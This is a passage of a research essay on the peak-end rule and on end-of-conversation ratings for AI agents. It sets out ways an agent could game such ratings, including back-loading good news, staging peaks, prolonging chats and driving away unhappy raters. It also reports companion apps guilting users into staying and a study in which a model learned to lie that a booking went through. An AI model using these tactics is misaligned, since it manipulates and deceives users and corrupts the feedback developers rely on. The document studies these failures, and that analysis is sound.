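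"How was your chat?" is more like the vague question than the precise one. But remembering four weeks of happiness is very different from remembering a forty-minute chat, and the effects didn't generalise well even within the study. For instance, the last report had no effect on remembered stress.

### Whether an ending counts because it comes last

A better ending also improves the average, so a test of whether people give endings extra weight has to move the same improvement to different places in the episode. Hsu and colleagues report that Finn and Miele did something like this with mathematics tests. People preferred tests with the easier questions at the end to tests with them in the middle, but they also preferred tests with them at the beginning, so the end was not the only position that mattered.

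Tully and Meyvis (2016), in *Questioning the End Effect*, argue that the end of an experience does not count for more simply because it comes last. They reproduced findings that look like an end effect, then gathered evidence that other processes caused them.

An ending might matter even if people give it no special weight, because that is usually when they learn whether they got what they came for. The airline's customer learned only from the last message that she would get her refund. If she gave five stars because of the refund, her rating will match how she felt at the end even if those feelings didn't influence it.

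A small model shows how this could mislead a researcher. Let $M$ be a customer's average feeling before the last message, and let $G$ be 1 if she gets the refund and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose that her rating is

$$R = aM + bG,$$

with no term for how she feels at the end. Her final feeling is $E = cG + \text{noise}$, since good news cheers people up. A researcher who records $M$ and $E$ but not $G$ will find that the final feeling predicts the rating. If the refund is unrelated to how the earlier part of the chat went, the apparent weight on $E$ is

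$$\frac{bc\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}{c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

Suppose half the customers get a refund, which adds two stars to their rating and four points to their final feeling, and that random noise in final feeling has a variance of 4. Each point of final feeling would then appear to add a quarter of a star, although it has no effect on the rating. If the researcher also controlled for who got a refund, this apparent effect would disappear.

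The two explanations make different predictions about the chat. If customers respond to how they feel at the end, a warm goodbye raises the rating even when the agent refuses the refund. If they respond to the news about the refund, the goodbye has no effect, and the customer would have given the same rating if the agent had approved the refund in the tenth minute and spent the last half hour on dull paperwork. An experiment could vary the outcome, the warmth of the last message and when the customer learns the outcome, to see which affect the rating.

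Li and colleagues argue that the end of a medical visit is the most informative part for patients as well as the most memorable. Patients can't easily judge a doctor's skill while she takes a pulse or writes a prescription, but when she explains at the end what to do at home, they can tell whether the plan is clear and fits their complaint. Among the study's 324 outpatients, ratings of the end of the visit correlated most strongly with trust in the doctor (0.86), but the correlations for the process (0.84) and its high points (0.83) were almost as strong. The patients also gave all these ratings in one questionnaire, so a general liking for the doctor could have raised every answer.

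How an ending feels seems to affect memory, at least for short, painful episodes, even when it gives people no news about success. In the randomised colonoscopy trial, the extra minutes at the end told patients nothing about their health, and the students with a hand in cold water had no goal except to finish. In both studies, people still remembered episodes with better endings more favourably. When people come to get something done, part of the apparent end effect is probably a sensible response to the result.

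### Apps, search sessions and chatbots

Studies of software come closer to the airline's case, but they are few and small. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, tested a Chinese vocabulary app with 32 students, who learned either four or eight words. Afterwards the students watched a recording of their screen and rated how they had felt on each page. The average of the peak and end correlated with their overall rating at 0.76, and the average over all the pages at 0.31. This is one of the clearest results favoring the peak-end rule over the plain average, although the page ratings are reconstructions. Ratings of the longer and shorter tasks didn't reliably differ, but with sixteen students in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. Xie and Li call this a weak test of duration neglect.

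In a second experiment with 56 students, Xie and Li redesigned one or both of two pages with brighter colours and friendly cartoon figures. The pages were the one announcing that the task is complete, which they expected to be the peak, and the check-in page that closes the session. Redesigning either page raised the overall rating, and redesigning one helped less when the other already had the new look. So a purely visual change to the ending can make people rate software more highly, even though the words they have to learn stay the same. But Xie and Li never redesigned a page in the middle, so they can't show that the cartoons worked better at the end than they would have elsewhere. The task also took only about three minutes, so the last page was a large part of the experience. Higher ratings also went along with better learning, since students who saw both new pages remembered more words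 than students who saw neither.

Research on conversational search, in which people find information by talking to a system, suggests that it matters why a session ends. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) had 51 users bring their own questions to 25 people who acted as the search system. After each dialogue, the users rated every turn and then the whole session, and outside annotators later rated the same material. Chu and colleagues then tried to predict users' satisfaction with the session from the turn ratings. Their predictions from the annotators' turn ratings improved when the model also represented the user's decision to continue or stop. Someone may stop searching because they have found the answer or because they have given up, and the last turn means something different in each case. This fits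 the idea that the way a session ends helps show whether it succeeded, though Chu and colleagues did not set out to test that.

The most direct evidence on chatbots comes from Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. Paid workers chatted with one of four bots for six turns each. They marked each reply they found engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end they rated the bot from 1 to 5 on similar qualities. When Smith and colleagues used the marks for each turn to predict the final score, later turns generally had more weight. The researchers suggest the workers may have remembered recent turns better.

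Another possible reason is that the first turns were mostly greetings, which Smith and colleagues note elsewhere in the same study may be hard to judge. A worker with a perfect memory might still give "Hi, how are you?" little weight. Learning whether the chat had succeeded is an unlikely explanation here, because the workers had no problem to solve and the chat simply stopped after the sixth turn.

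The pattern that Smith and colleagues describe is also gradual. It would arise if people kept an overall impression and updated it after each turn. Suppose each update moves the impression a fixed fraction $k$ of the way towards that turn's quality. The last turn then has weight $k$, the one before it $k(1-k)$, the one before that $k(1-k)^2$, and so on. With $k = 0.2$, the last turn has a weight of 0.20 and the turn five places earlier has a weight of about 0.07. The last few turns all matter under this rule, so a good final message can only partly make up for what came just before it.

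Scores also depend on who gives a rating and what that person is like. Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues studied an experimental agent that asked people for a score from 1 to 5 at the end of each conversation (*Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, 2022). Of the 760 people they followed, 307 gave one. More agreeable people gave higher scores, but agreeableness and extraversion together explained only 4.5% of the variation. The study did not measure how people felt during the conversation, so its data cannot show how much the ending affected the scores.

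These studies are thin evidence about chatbots. Smith and colleagues tested bots that predate the current generation of assistants, based each final score on about 70 conversations per bot, and used six turns of small talk, which is very different from spending forty minutes pursuing a refund. None of these studies recorded people's feelings throughout a long conversation with a modern assistant and compared them with the rating at the end. It is reasonable to expect endings to matter in such conversations, given the findings on pain, apps and short chats, but nobody can tell from these studies how many stars a better last message would add.

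Developers also use language models to score conversations in place of people. Evidence about human memory doesn't transfer directly to these judges, because they have the whole transcript available when they score it. They could still give more weight to some positions in the transcript than others. Finding out would require testing the judges themselves, for example by moving the same good or bad turn to different places in a transcript.

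## What an agent gains when it is rated at the end

A simple formula can show what an agent would gain from a better last message if endings carry extra weight.

### The rating as a formula

Divide a conversation into $n$ turns of equal length, and let $q_i$ be the customer's moment utility during turn $i$, on the same scale from −10 to +10 as before. Her experienced utility is then proportional to the sum of the $q_i$. Suppose that her end-of-interaction rating is instead

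$$R = a \times \text{mean} + b \times \text{peak} + c \times \text{end}.$$

Here the peak is the turn furthest from zero in either direction. If the weights add up to 1, a conversation that stays at 6 throughout gets a rating of 6. The weights used here, $a = 0.5$ and $b = c = 0.25$, are only illustrative, since estimates of the ending's effect range from strong to none.

Now improve one turn in the middle by one point, without making it the new peak. The mean rises by $1/n$, so the rating rises by $a/n$. Improving the last turn by one point, again leaving the peak unchanged, raises the rating by $a/n + c$. The last turn is therefore worth

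$$\frac{a/n + c}{a/n} = 1 + \frac{cn}{a}$$

times as much as a middle turn. That is 6 times as much in a conversation of 10 turns and 26 times as much in one of 50. The ratio grows because each middle turn becomes a smaller part of the mean, while the last turn keeps its own weight. Even with $c = 0.05$, the last of 50 turns would count six times as much as a middle one. (This assumes that the ending keeps its weight as conversations get longer, and it may not.)

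So an agent can get a better rating for a worse conversation. Compare two policies, or ways of behaving:

| Policy | Turns | Sum | Mean | Peak | End | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Ten at 6 | 60 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Back-loaded | Nine at 5, then one at 9 | 54 | 5.4 | 9 | 9 | 7.2 |

The back-loaded policy scores 0.6 points lower than the steady policy on the mean but 3 points higher on both the peak and the end, so it gets the higher rating whenever $3(b + c)$ is greater than $0.6a$. With weights that add up to 1, this happens when the peak and the end together have more than a sixth of the weight. If customers rated only by the mean, the steady policy would get the higher rating, 6 to 5.4.

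An agent often doesn't have to choose between a good ending and good earlier turns. If it solves the problem in the middle of a chat, the customer will usually be happy at the end, and once the last turn is as good as it can be, the agent can raise the rating further only by improving the other turns. But the agent can game the rating when it can lift the customer's final mood without having done the earlier work, for instance with a warm apology or a promise that she can't check yet.

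Some developers deliberately put all the weight on the end. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to comfort simulated users. A second language model played the user and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The final score became the reward for the whole dialogue, which corresponds to $c = 1$ in the formula. Early replies still matter, because each new score builds on the last one, but the agent gets the same reward for a user who is miserable for nine turns and recovers in the tenth as for one who felt fine throughout. Training raised the model's benchmark score from 13.3 to 79.2, but the benchmark also uses the final emotion score, so we can't tell from this gain how the simulated users felt along the way. *EIBench* (2026) tracks how upset a simulated user is and how willing they are to engage with the model, and it also bases its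 score only on their state at the end of the dialogue.

### Ways to raise the rating without a better conversation

The formula rewards several distinct kinds of rating gaming. Each row of this table gives an invented example, with the same weights as before.

| Exploit | Turns without it | Turns with it | Sum | Rating | What the agent must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding good work back | One at 6, then nine at 1 | Nine at −1, then one at 6 | 15 → −3 | 2.5 → 2.85 | Order |
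| Staging one peak | Ten at 6 | Nine at 5, with one at 10 in the middle | 60 → 55 | 6 → 6.5 | Where its effort goes |
| Adding a mild ending | Ten at −6 | Ten at −6, then one at −2 | −60 → −62 | −6 → −4.8 | Length |
| Wasting time | Ten at −3 | Fifty at −3 | −30 → −150 | −3 → −3 | Length |
| Stopping at a high point | 4, 9, 5, 3 | 4, 9 | 21 → 13 | 5.6 → 7.75 | Length or the timing of the rating |

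An agent can gain by holding good work back until the end. The airline's agent might discover in the first minute that the customer qualifies for a refund but not tell her until the last. She worries the whole time, instead of going through the paperwork in a decent mood, and then feels relieved just before the rating prompt appears.

People who design services have studied this kind of scheduling openly. Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016), in *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, worked out how to maximise satisfaction among customers who get used to the level of service they receive and gradually forget the earlier parts. A short experience should get steadily better. A long one should start well, dip and then rise steeply, and should spend most of its time on the activities with the lowest level of service, because these make the final rise steeper.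 An airline chat agent that followed this schedule in a long conversation would take the customer through many tedious steps before giving them the good news.

**Staging one peak.** An agent could put its effort into one memorable gesture, such as a surprise voucher, and let the other turns get slightly worse. A turn that is already the peak counts $1 + bn/a$ times as much toward the rating as an ordinary turn. With these weights, the last turn has the same advantage.

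The gesture may work even better after something unpleasant. In *A Theory of Interior Peaks* (2021), Li, Dai and Qi assume that a customer compares each activity's utility $u$ with a reference level $r$, which drifts towards whatever she is currently getting. Her enjoyment at time $t$ is $v(t) = u(t) - r(t)$, and the remembered utility of an experience that lasts until $T$ is

$$\int_0^T v(t)\,e^{-\omega(T - t)}\,dt,$$

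where $\omega$ is the rate at which she forgets. The peak activity has a lower $\omega$ than the others because people remember it better. When the best place for the peak is somewhere in the middle, the best schedule puts a low point directly before or after it. A designer who can choose the activities may even do best by picking the most and least enjoyable ones and leaving out those in between. The simpler formula for $R$ has no reference level, so a low point can only hurt there, but a customer who judges by contrast would give the agent a reason to disappoint her on purpose.

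The best activity may belong at the beginning or in the middle of an experience, rather than at the end, if enjoying one activity makes people enjoy the next one more. *The Engineering of Consumer Experiences Under Affect Assimilation and Quality Contrast* models this carry-over. When things might go wrong, it can also help to keep the best activity in reserve and use it to recover from a bad outcome. The paper fitted its model to data on films, books, tourist attractions and restaurants, and found carry-over in all four. If chats work the same way, end-of-interaction ratings also reward an agent for a good first message.

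**Adding a mild ending.** An agent can use the result of the cold-water experiment to get a higher rating after a bad chat. It keeps the customer for another turn that is still annoying, but less so. This only works if the agent can prolong the conversation.

The formula has no term for length, so forty extra turns at the same level don't change the agent's rating. An agent might still waste time because that is easier than being efficient, or because the extra turns help it in some other way.

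In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find unsupported claims in text. If the model's answer was poor, a teacher model could give it a hint and let it try again. If only the last attempt had been rewarded, the model could have gained by failing on purpose to get hints, so they averaged the reward over all attempts. A short interaction and a long one can have the same average, so they also multiplied the reward by $1 - (k - 1)p$, where $k$ is the number of turns and $p$ is a penalty for each extra turn.

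The incentive is worse when developers reward agents for longer conversations. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) warns that agents may then ask repetitive questions or refuse to let a conversation end, without improving it.

**Stopping at a high point.** In the table's example, the agent ends the chat right after the good news and skips two duller turns, in which it might have checked the customer's bank details. If it controls only when the customer is asked for a rating, it can ask right after the good news and then check the details. The customer loses nothing in that case, but the airline gets a misleading rating.

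An agent could also influence who gives a rating. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a system that asked users of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for a score from 1 to 5 at the end of a conversation. Users could avoid giving a score by closing the application, and according to the paper, many who did so had probably found the chatbot very poor. An agent that drove away its unhappiest users before the rating prompt would raise its average score.

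Replacing the rating with a sum of moment utility would change these incentives but not remove them all. An agent rewarded by the sum does best to end the conversation at once if every further turn is unpleasant, and never to end it if every turn is pleasant. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of test environments for learning algorithms, includes a pair designed to expose this kind of bias. Every step is worth +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, and the agent can leave early. An algorithm that tends to leave early does badly in the first environment and does well in the second for the wrong reason.

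Developers can stop the agent from controlling how long an interaction lasts. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) removed variable-length episodes from its simulated robot tasks and Atari games because the way an episode ended gave the agent information about the task that should have come from human feedback. Fixing both the length and the time of the rating would rule out the last three exploits in the table, but the agent could still hold back good work or stage a peak. A fixed length also seems impractical for some uses, such as an airline's customer service chat.

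### Why one message has no fixed value

In standard reinforcement learning, the agent's total is the sum of the rewards it earns at each step, and each reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The rating $R$ is non-Markovian, because the value of a message depends on the history before it. A fourth turn at 8 raises $R$ from 5 to about 6.9 if the first three turns were at 5, but lowers it from 9 to about 8.6 if they were at 9, so no single reward for a turn at 8 can be right in both conversations.

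The main difficulty comes from the peak and from variation in length, rather than from the ending. If every conversation had ten turns and the agent knew which turn it was on, each turn could earn $a/10$ for every point of quality, and the last turn could earn an extra $c$. The peak can't be divided among turns this way, because a turn only counts as the peak if no other turn is more intense. The mean can't be either when the length varies, because each new turn reduces the share of all the others.

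Researchers who learn rewards from human judgements have usually assumed that people add up independent judgements of each step. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, make this assumption while acknowledging that the peak-end rule conflicts with it when people watch behaviour unfold, as in a video. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, relax it. They write the overall score as

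$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $h$ is a hidden record that the rule $\delta$ updates at every step. The record can stand for something in the environment that the agent's state leaves out, or for something in the rater's mind, such as mood.

To compute the rating $R$, the record needs only four numbers: how many turns there have been, their total, the most intense one so far and the latest one. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show more generally in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* that a program can track a mean or a maximum by updating a few running figures as each reward arrives. They also give a small example in which the agent's best path depends on whether rewards are aggregated by sum, mean or maximum, even though the rewards along each path stay the same.

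In one test by Early and colleagues, a treasure was worth nothing unless the agent had already picked up a key. The record of the agent's position didn't include whether it had the key. A reward model that evaluated each step separately predicted the overall scores badly, with an average squared error of 7.8, while models with a memory had errors of 0.5 or less. A program generated the scores, so this is evidence that models with a memory can recover a reward that depends on history, but not that they can recover how people give star ratings.

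Early and colleagues suggest, as one use, an agent that plans holidays and learns from customers' star ratings, which reflect an unknown mixture of biases such as the peak-end rule. The agent could then concentrate the schedule and budget on key moments to earn more stars from future customers. In a footnote, they ask whether an agent should maximise the reward with the bias left in or taken out. They leave the question to others, but think a reward model has to represent the bias either way.

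Leaving it out may create another problem. Suppose a reward model can only score messages one at a time and add up the scores, and the company fits it to ratings that depend heavily on endings. The model may then give high scores to whatever endings tend to contain, such as thanks and good wishes, wherever these appear in the chat. One chatbot trained on users' feedback did learn to say "bye".

Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* that when a reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on history, the best policy may depend on history too. An agent might wrap up quickly if the chat has just reached a high point and add a friendly closing turn if it has gone badly. Elahi and colleagues proved that an algorithm can learn from a single score at the end of each episode, with its average shortfall from the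 best policy shrinking towards zero as episodes accumulate. Their proof assumes that the algorithm is given a model of how the environment responds to each action and a list of the features of an episode that might matter. They avoided history-dependent policies in practice because searching for them takes too much computation. A language model can at least represent such a policy, because its input includes the earlier conversation.

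### How training finds these behaviours

An agent doesn't need to know any psychology to do any of this. One method in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* makes each response in a conversation more likely in proportion to the user's final score. If the airline's customer gives five stars, her agent's third request for a booking number gets as much credit as its apology at the end. Over many chats, though, such apologies appear more often in highly rated conversations, while tedious requests appear in conversations with high and low ratings alike. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to end with an apology.

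Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. Let $g$ measure how much of some behaviour a response contains, and let $r$ be its reward. If training finds the best trade-off between high reward and staying close to the starting model, the average amount of the behaviour changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, e^{\beta r})}{\mathrm{E}[e^{\beta r}]},$$

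where both the covariance and the average in the denominator are for responses from the starting model, and a larger $\beta$ means that training pushes harder towards reward. When $\beta$ is small, the change is roughly $\beta$ times the covariance between the behaviour and the reward. A behaviour that tends to accompany high reward therefore becomes more common, whatever the reason for the connection.

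Suppose that the starting model uses the back-loaded policy in 10% of its conversations and the steady one in the rest. The back-loaded policy is rated 7.2 and the steady one 6. With $\beta = 1$, the back-loaded share rises to 27%, and with $\beta = 3$ it rises to 80%. The calculation uses the conversations' ratings but no information about memory or endings. The increase also depends on the starting share. If the model never used the back-loaded policy, training would have nothing to amplify, and if it always used it, the share couldn't rise.

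Shapira and colleagues applied their theorem to sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, and did not study endings. The theorem covers any behaviour measurable in this way, so it also applies to endings if better endings do earn higher ratings. Real training only approximates the optimum that the theorem describes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that manipulation emerged when researchers trained models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The paper likewise predicts such manipulation whichever training method developers use, because the root cause is imperfect feedback.

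### When the learning algorithm overweights the peak

So far, the customer's rating has been biased and the agent has learned from it correctly. Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) found in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* that the learning algorithm itself can be biased, even when every reward is accurate.

One experiment used a small environment with two paths of ten steps each. One path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The other gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps. Rewards count for 5% less with each step of delay, so the steady path is worth 16.05 and the other 12.81. A small neural network then had to estimate these values from 1,000 episodes.

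The network learned with eligibility traces, which pass credit for a reward back to earlier steps. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how far back the credit goes, from only the step just before ($\lambda = 0$) to the whole episode ($\lambda = 1$). When $\lambda$ was between about 0.15 and 0.50, the network assigned a higher value to the path with the peak than to the steady one. Veselý and colleagues explain that a large reward produces a large error, which causes a large change to the network's weights. Because the same weights serve many steps, one large change can outweigh the combined effect of many small rewards. The bias disappeared when they switched from plain gradient descent to RMSprop, which scales each update down according to the recent size of the gradients.

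This remedy would not correct a bias in the customer's own rating. Even if the customer added up every minute perfectly, the agent could still learn to overvalue peaks. An agent could also have both biases at once, so a developer who saw it chasing peaks would have to check the ratings and the learning algorithm separately.

Veselý and colleagues also suggest that a similar mechanism might explain the peak-end rule in people, but their evidence comes from one small network. Their path with the peak also ended on a reward, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the peak from that of the ending. People showed the same pattern when they judged rows of numbers like 2-5-8-4, a task that didn't require learning from repeated rewards. The practical risk for chatbots may be small, since developers usually train large language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale updates in much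 the same way as RMSprop.

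## How deployed chatbots handle the end of a conversation

An agent rated at the end of a conversation has a reason to improve its last message. According to results companies have published, Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving, and several companion apps try to stop people from leaving.

### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned these hearts into a reward for training.

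They picked hearts partly because people who leave them tend to come back. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who like the chatbot probably leave more hearts and return more, so the correlation doesn't show that earning extra hearts would bring anyone back.

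Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict a reply's chance of getting a heart. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply and a label showing whether the reply got a heart. They used the model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests.

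They trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts. In a live test, they assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
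| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% rise means about 280 more per million messages. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 37%, but it is probably too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent when one person can send many. The helpfulness score fell by 16% in the aggressive version. That score comes from a separate reward model trained on paid annotators' judgments.

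Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it answered that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye almost every time. Han and colleagues found this kind of repetition only in the aggressive version and describe the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking. That description seems a little generous, because the moderate version already showed about three-fifths of the aggressive version's increase in "bye" and all of its drop in follow-up questions, with only about a third of its gain in hearts.

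The added goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. Messages with "bye" were about twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If the added goodbyes got hearts at the same rate, raising their share of messages by two percentage points would raise the total number of hearts by about 2%. The rest of the increase probably came from the warmer tone that Han and colleagues noticed throughout the replies. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone is likely to matter most.

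The reward model predicted fairly accurately when users would leave a heart, so a poor reward model isn't the main explanation either. On a fixed set of prompts, training raised the predicted chance of a heart by 33% in the aggressive version, and real users left 28% more hearts. The problem is that a heart is a poor measure of whether a reply was good.

### Bias in memory and selection in when people rate

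Han and colleagues attribute the goodbyes to when users leave hearts. Users generally leave one to close a conversation, so the message they attach it to is often a farewell.

This can happen even if nobody's memory is biased. For a message $m$,

$$P(\text{heart} \mid m) = P(\text{user rates} \mid m) \times P(\text{user likes } m \mid \text{user rates}).$$

In a hypothetical example, people in the middle of a task rate 0.2% of replies and like half of those, so 0.1% of replies get a heart. People who are about to leave rate 0.5% of replies and like 40% of those, so 0.2% get a heart. Farewells therefore get hearts twice as often as other replies, even though raters like a smaller share of them. This selection effect comes from when people rate, and it affects the first factor in the formula. A chatbot can exploit it by producing the kind of message people see when they are in the mood to rate.

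The Meta result doesn't demonstrate the peak-end rule, a memory bias in which people looking back on a whole episode give too much weight to its peak or its ending. Users give a heart to a single message they have just read, so there is little to misremember.

Memory may still play some part. A user who leaves a heart on "Take care!" might mean it as thanks for the whole conversation. Han and colleagues acknowledge that feedback at the end of a long conversation may also reflect earlier replies, and that a reward model may not assign credit to the right reply. The farewell would then be rewarded for the earlier replies.

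An experiment could separate the two explanations, selection and memory bias. Suppose Meta asked randomly chosen users to rate randomly chosen messages, and everyone answered. This would remove selection, so farewells should lose their advantage if selection caused it. Memory bias would persist in a similar test with ratings of whole conversations, because customers who overweight the ending do so regardless of who else answers. The airline shows every customer the rating prompt under the last message, so its agent can't earn a rating just by sounding as if the chat is over, but it can still influence which customers answer.

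Another weakness of hearts as training data is that a reply with no reaction counts as a zero, so a useful reply in the middle of a conversation gets the same label as a useless one unless the user reacts to it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then gave one to the final concrete answer. A model that predicted thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions.

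Nie and colleagues also found what they call an ending bias. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-night wishes are common. They link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The study was small, and they give no figures for either pattern. Still, the finding about clarifying questions is the evidence from a deployed chatbot that bears most closely on the worry about the middle of a conversation. An airline agent that doesn't ask which flight a customer means may give her a long, confident answer about the wrong one.

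Because of these biases, Nie and colleagues decided against using such signals directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. They did use two of them to help select training examples: the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user would write again within ten minutes. These two can conflict at the end of a chat, when a teasing question may be more likely than a friendly goodbye to get another message but less likely to get a thumbs-up.

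### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer AI characters as friends, partners or confidants, and make money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Most of them therefore have a financial incentive to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how the apps respond when users say they are leaving.

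Many users end a conversation without saying goodbye. Users said farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two datasets from newer companion chatbots. Farewells became more common as conversations got longer and appeared in more than half of the longest ones, so the users who give an app a chance to respond to a goodbye are often its most engaged.

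For the audit, De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, and then the researchers sent a scripted farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. The share they judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. They found no manipulative replies from Flourish, a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, and left it out of the average.

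In a later experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then sent a farewell. The companion answered with one of six replies chosen at random, and people could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from an imaginary app and rated how inclined they would be to stop using it.

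| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hinting at something more to say | 15.5% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 13.4% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 19.8% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
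| Complaining that it is too soon | 34.2% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21.1% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

(The remaining kind in the audit, carrying on as if the user had said nothing, made up 3.2% and wasn't part of the experiments.)

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did. The relative effects are very large because hardly anyone writes after a neutral goodbye, but even the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half.

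People didn't stay because they were having fun. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the hint that there was something more to say reported no more enjoyment than those who got a neutral goodbye. They were more curious, and the effect was just as strong after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after the manipulative replies, but it didn't explain extra time, which suggests short, irritated answers. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. About 75% of these people said again that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. (People reported their feelings only after the chat was over, so this is weaker evidence about why they stayed than about whether they did.)

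Meta's model was rewarded with hearts and ended conversations too early, whereas these companion apps gain by prolonging them. Training an app on minutes or message counts would encourage these replies, while training it on stars given after the last message would probably discourage most of them, because people dislike an app that pretends to grab their arm.

Hinting at something more to say would do well under either approach, because it kept people longest and didn't make them detectably more inclined to abandon the app. But people in the last experiment read only one message, from an app they had never used. Someone who hears "before you go, I want to say one more thing" every evening may feel differently.

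### Did training cause it?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies that try to keep users from leaving came from training for engagement, from the developers' instructions to the model or from some side effect of fine-tuning.

There are other plausible causes. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. On Character.ai at least, users write the characters, so a character may act jealous because a user wrote it that way. Language models are also trained on a great deal of fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay, and might produce such lines in a romantic role-play without being rewarded for it.

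Flourish is the best evidence that business incentives matter, but it is only one app, and it differs from the others in purpose as well as in how it earns money. The other five all profit from longer use, yet their rates range from 13.5% to 59%, a spread that incentives alone don't explain.

Training can certainly teach a model to prolong a conversation. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) describes a model that earned an extra reward for working out what kind of user it was talking to. When it collected this reward afresh on every turn, it learned to make conversations longer, and their quality suffered. The better design rewarded only the change since the previous turn. If $p_t$ is how well the model understands the user after turn $t$, the changes add up to

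$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - p_{t-1}) = p_T - p_0,$$

so extra turns earn nothing unless the model learns something from them. This makes it plausible that a companion app trained on message counts would learn to cling. Somebody would need to compare versions of the same app before and after such training to find out whether that is what happened.

### Simulated users

Researchers have more control when a language model simulates the user and gives the feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in several kinds of conversation. In one, which resembles the airline's, a user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted the problem, so it learned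 to lie and say the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, but Williams and colleagues made only 2% of them likely to reward it. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everybody else sensible advice. Adding ordinary safety data to the training helped little. Having a second model filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying to subtler attempts to discourage the user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no problems in the trained models.

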